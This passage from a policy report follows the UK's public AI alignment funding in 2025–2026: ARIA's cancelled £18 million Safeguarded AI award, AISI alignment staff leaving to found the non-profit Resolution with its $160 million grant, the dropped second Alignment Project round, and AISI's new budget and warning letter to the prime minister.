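ARIA must therefore consider outside experts' views, but those experts have no vote on what it funds. A reviewer could argue that Dalrymple's whole thesis is wrong, and he could still fund the proposal. The colleagues who question him at the selection meeting check whether the process was fair and whether the choices serve the programme's objective, which he wrote. Following the rules should produce a record of scores and reasons. If ARIA ever opens that record to researchers, they could study its directors' choices as Goldstein and Kearney studied those at ARPA-E.

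### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA planned to fund the machine learning part of the programme with a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the budget. It first paid a few teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. In June 2025 it opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call (2025) required the winner to be a non-profit organisation based in Britain, with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could not run the work directly but could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Applicants could submit up to 50 pages, up to 40 of them on how they would govern, finance and protect the organisation. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

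ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. Close to the deadline, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple, who had not realised this was possible, agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call.

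A research council would have found it hard to move this quickly. Dalrymple did not have to persuade a committee that had approved the original plan. If he was right about the technology, two conversations kept £18 million of public money from funding work that companies were about to do anyway.

That speed depended partly on unfunded work by applicants. Teams without first-phase funding may have spent up to 14 weeks writing a proposal, recruiting staff and asking donors for conditional pledges for a competition that ended without a winner. If funders often run competitions this way, good teams will become reluctant to enter.

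### A new director and a narrower goal

ARIA soon changed the third part of the programme too. It dropped a planned second round on applications in physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, although the teams it had already funded could finish their projects. ARIA explained on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the plan had relied partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events had proved this false.

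Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, its technical specialist, replaced him as director. In May 2026, Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She had given up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers and instead wanted to make society more resilient by helping AI systems write software with proofs that it is secure. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

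ARIA opened a call for the cybersecurity work, which closed on 1 July, and later opened a rolling call. According to a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA reviews proposals for the rolling call every quarter and may fund none of them. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they build to test whether the proofs hold up in practice. This gives the director evidence much sooner than a two-year grant would, and from people with no stake in the system's success.

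These changes bear on the worry that a single author will not notice a mistake in the agenda. Dalrymple publicly acknowledged one about 21 months after the first thesis. But anyone following AI could see this mistake, because new models kept exceeding his forecasts. Nothing comparable tested his belief that mathematical proof is a good route to safe AI, and ARIA responded to the forecasting mistake by spending more on that route.

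The change of director was a weaker check on the programme than it would have been in a larger field. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before its launch, took part in the conversation that ended the £18 million competition, and still has Dalrymple as an adviser. That made the handover easy for the funded teams, but a director from outside might have asked whether the extra money should go to the mathematical tools.

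The table sets these arrangements beside the Alignment Project.

| Scheme | Who writes the priorities | Who picks the projects | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AISI's alignment team, with collaborators | the alignment team shortlists, then reviewers and a moderation board assess | over £27 million |
| Canada's government-directed projects | the government | the government, with the National Research Council doing the work | part of the C$23 million that does not go to CIFAR |
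| CIFAR's programme | CIFAR's directors with advice from its council, alongside the ministry's priority areas | the council and external experts assess, at least in the October 2025 call | C$27 million |
| Canada's four alignment projects | AISI | not public, though AISI probably made the first cut | up to C$1 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | the programme director | the director recommends after outside review, and the chief executive approves | £59 million |

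## The agenda's authors leave and the second round is not held, May to December 2026

When the AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's 60 grants in February 2026, it told researchers that applications for the next round would "open this summer". Capacity also reported that a second round would follow within the year, but the institute did not open one. Between February and August, its chief scientist and several members of the alignment team left to found a non-profit in California, and the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

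### Irving's departure

In May, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he would soon leave and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He later told 80,000 Hours that living in the United States was better for his partner. He called AISI his favourite job so far, said he would stay on as an adviser, and invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job".

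When Irving started, about 80 percent of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, he spent about 20 percent of his time on alignment and the rest on most of AISI's other research, especially on catastrophic risks. So AISI was losing a general scientific adviser as well as the person most closely associated with its alignment agenda.

Irving also changed his mind about where safety research belongs. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical research aside to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do needed a company's models and computers. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research, such as training at full scale or examining the internal workings of the newest models, is easier inside a company. But people who do that research easily come to think it is the only kind that matters, and groupthink narrows their choices further.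 He argued that the companies' few strategies might not be enough, and that independent organisations might supply the ones that work.

This is also a good argument for the Alignment Project, but it would apply equally to a scheme run by a charity. Irving made a similar distinction, writing that some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some simply because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people.

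In the interview he listed three things AISI could offer that AI companies could not. It is close to the national security agencies, which hold information that researchers need to assess some risks. It is also close to policymakers, and in his first days at AISI he was asked to check the wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. Finally, some governments listen only to other governments, so research by non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research got a better hearing abroad when AISI presented it alongside its own.

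Irving therefore thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. The companies already employ so many that one more adds little, and colleagues would probably continue most of a departing researcher's work. He conceded it would be bad if they all left at once.

None of his three advantages matters much for awarding grants. AISI's position probably helped it to attract Canadian and Australian public money, but a charity can pay a complexity theorist as easily as a government can. Alignment research and its funding were probably among the easiest of AISI's main activities to continue elsewhere. Testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities would be much harder to move out of government.

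### The new organisation

The founders launched their non-profit in June under the name Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post, came from Timaeus with three colleagues. More researchers from both groups joined them. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

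Resolution's research plan continues much of what the alignment team had wanted to do. The founders want reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will behave as well in the world as it does in tests. They still hope for mathematical guarantees, but plan to prove them under simplifying assumptions rather than for real neural networks. They then plan to look for ways to make real training resemble those assumptions more closely.

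The founders listed five research areas at the launch. Four have close counterparts in AISI's lists of July 2025: scalable oversight (including debate), learning theory, game theory and heuristic arguments. The fifth, personas, is the study of why a model's traits tend to change together. For example, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to praise dictators. Cryptography and cognitive science, which each had a list in the call, are not among the five. The founders said the areas could change depending on which research directors joined them.

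Two parts of the plan differ more from AISI's approach. The first is automation. Irving said in the interview that AISI's alignment team had bet on building up the field, and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". Its founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI's recent progress in mathematics, including its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They expect theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof, which lets researchers discard false results with little effort. They are less sure that AI systems can choose good definitions or worthwhile theorems, and they say automation might not work in time.

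The second difference is that the founders want to do most of the research within one organisation. They argue that separate organisations exchange ideas too slowly, because teams that share results every six months would get only six exchanges if superintelligence arrived in three years. If a learning theorist finds an obstacle, the founders want the people working on debate to hear about it the same week.

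This might matter for debate, for example. Game theorists might prove that honesty is the best strategy under some set of rules, but the proof would be of little use if learning theorists found that ordinary training never reaches it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left a similar gap when they proved that a good enough estimator exists but not that anyone could train one.

Both arguments count somewhat against the scheme the founders had just run. The Alignment Project paid 60 scattered teams, most of which had no reason to talk to one another between reports. But people in a single organisation are more likely to share a mistaken assumption, and the grants went to people in subjects that Resolution may never cover. The founders acknowledge part of this problem and plan to give each research director a lot of freedom over topics and hiring, although all the directors will report to Irving.

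Resolution's founders also explained why they had not joined an AI company. They said company teams had put too much of their effort into a few experimental approaches, and that new arrivals tend to get drawn into urgent work on current models. They added that independence makes it easier to speak out if the research turns up only obstacles, writing "We might need to yell". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point in Resolution's favour when he covered the launch in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*. The founders did not say whether they thought a government office would have restricted them in the same way.

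### A grant larger than the whole Alignment Project

In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported that the charitable funder had promised $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with.

| | US dollars | Pounds, at about $1.34 | Compared with the £27 million Alignment Project |
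|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional part | $108 million | £81 million | 3 times |
| Conditional part | $52 million | £39 million | 1.4 times |
| Whole grant | $160 million | £119 million | 4.4 times |

The unconditional part alone would have covered the Alignment Project's shortfall of November 2025 about five times over.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in how many people the money supports. Resolution has to pay full salaries, which it sets well above what charities and universities normally offer, and buy a lot of computing power. Many Alignment Project grants went to professors whose universities already paid them. If each of the 60 projects supports two researchers, the scheme supports 120 people, more than Resolution hopes to employ in two years.

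The money also came much faster. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, whereas AISI needed more than five months after its deadline to announce 60 much smaller ones. A donor that already knows the people and doesn't have to compare hundreds of applications can move that fast. But funding people the donor already knows is a poor way to find a physicist or an economist whom nobody in the field has met, which was the main purpose of AISI's open call.

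The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund research elsewhere, so the people who wrote AISI's questions and drew up its shortlist may soon choose grantees again, this time with private money. Resolution did not say in its announcement how much it would give away or how it would choose the recipients. As a private organisation, it can choose them without a competition or an outside panel.

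Resolution is also unlikely to replace AISI's grants for people at the start of their careers. Its founders plan to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. They admitted that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers and asked for ideas for creating posts for them. The Alignment Project had at least let grantees pay PhD students to work on their projects.

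### No second round in 2026

By 13 August, AISI had changed its plans. The UK government announced on the Alignment Project's website, without giving a reason, that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programmes.

The departures may explain why the second round was not held, because a smaller alignment team would have struggled to sift and coach another round of applicants within months. But no public statement connects the two events, and other explanations are plausible.

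The second round may not have been held because of a lack of money. If the first round used up the whole fund, a second would have needed new contributions from AISI and its backers. Another possible reason is the government reorganisation in July, which gave AISI new ministers just as it was due to open the round. AISI's managers may also have decided that 60 new projects were enough to supervise for a year. These explanations could all be partly true.

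The change of plan mattered most to the applicants AISI had turned down, because it had invited them to revise their proposals for a future round. The 41 who were shortlisted but not funded had the most to lose, since they had already written full proposals. They can submit these to other funders, but those funders may not share the priorities that AISI's experts had helped them to meet.

AISI also lost its best opportunity to correct the agenda. A new call would have given it a deadline for the more detailed lists it had promised, and a chance to use a year of readers' comments and the early experience of 60 teams. It does not appear to have published a revised set of questions.

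### Who supports the grantees now?

The 60 projects can continue without the people who designed the scheme, because the funding agreements are with the grantees' institutions and do not depend on any one staff member.

The research support is more vulnerable. AISI had told applicants to expect monthly calls with an expert, and it tied payments to progress on agreed milestones. A grants officer can check whether a team has published a dataset, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a partial proof about debate is progress or a dead end. Sixty calls a month would mean 12 for each member of a team of five, or six each for a team of ten. AISI has not published how many experts supported the projects before June or how many remain.

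In August the project's website still offered grantees "dedicated support" from AISI's alignment team. This is only weak evidence that the support continued as before, because AISI is slow to update its web pages. On 30 November, the page with the letter by de Zoete and Burnikell still described the institute as part of the abolished DSIT.

In October, the AI Security Institute's home page still listed alignment among the institute's areas of work and linked to the research agenda. The three pieces of work it featured were on cyber attacks, persuasion and a partnership with Google DeepMind. The page did not break down staff numbers by team, so outsiders cannot tell how many people at the institute still work on alignment.

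Rebuilding the team may be difficult. Irving said in the interview that AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior researchers than senior ones. Sponsoring a grant takes experience because the sponsor has to advise professors on how their work relates to alignment. Resolution is also looking for experienced alignment researchers, and pays more than most charities and universities. Its founders acknowledged that the field is short of people who can help start new organisations, and that their own recruitment might worsen the shortage.

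AISI's grant-making depended more on a few people than a research council's does. When officials leave a council, most of the specialists who judge its proposals can go on reviewing because they work elsewhere. At AISI, one team did most of the work, from writing the research questions to supporting grantees. Newcomers therefore didn't have to explain their projects to a different expert at every stage, but a few resignations could weaken every stage at once.

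ARPA-style agencies depend even more on individuals, but they plan for their directors to leave. At ARIA, Ammann published a new thesis after succeeding Dalrymple. Irving has stayed on as an adviser, as Dalrymple did, but AISI has not published a new alignment agenda that would show who now decides its priorities.

His advisory role could help the grantees, since he knows why AISI chose their projects. It also creates a new conflict of interest, because AISI might ask him what its next call should cover while he runs an organisation that works on the same subjects and might want to apply. AISI could reasonably ask for his technical opinion but keep him out of decisions about the topics and the winners. AISI does not appear to have published the terms of the role.

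### AISI's budget and plans in December 2026

On 23 October, five days before the Budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the £66 million a year that AISI reports on its website. It is almost exactly the size of Resolution's grant, but the government money has to support a much wider range of work.

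The newspaper did not report how many years the money would cover or whether any of it was for outside researchers. A second round as large as the first would use a little under a quarter of the money, or less if companies and charities contributed again. But the government presented the package as a defence against cyber attacks, biological threats and other dangers from AI, and gave another £100 million to a new AI biosecurity laboratory. This emphasis suggests that testing and security will be high priorities for AISI's share.

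A month later, AISI's directors in effect made a strong case to the prime minister for more alignment research. In their letter of 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Irving had given much the same reason for joining AISI in 2024.

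Burnham read two passages of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In one, AISI's directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the other, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The government published the letter that afternoon.

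The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded with four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wants people to be able to control AI at every level, developers to be open about risks and incidents, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and everyone to aim for the greatest public benefit. Independent checks would increase demand for the kind of specialists AISI already struggles to hire, since Burnham suggested that some of them might work inside the companies. Keeping AI under human control requires better control and alignment methods than researchers now have, but he did not say who should pay to develop them.

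All three of AISI's grant schemes have closed to applications, and it does not appear to have opened a new one by early December. Its only stated plan is to run further "academic grant programs", which it promised in August. If AISI means "academic" literally, the next scheme will be narrower than the Alignment Project, which was also open to companies and to non-profits such as LawZero.
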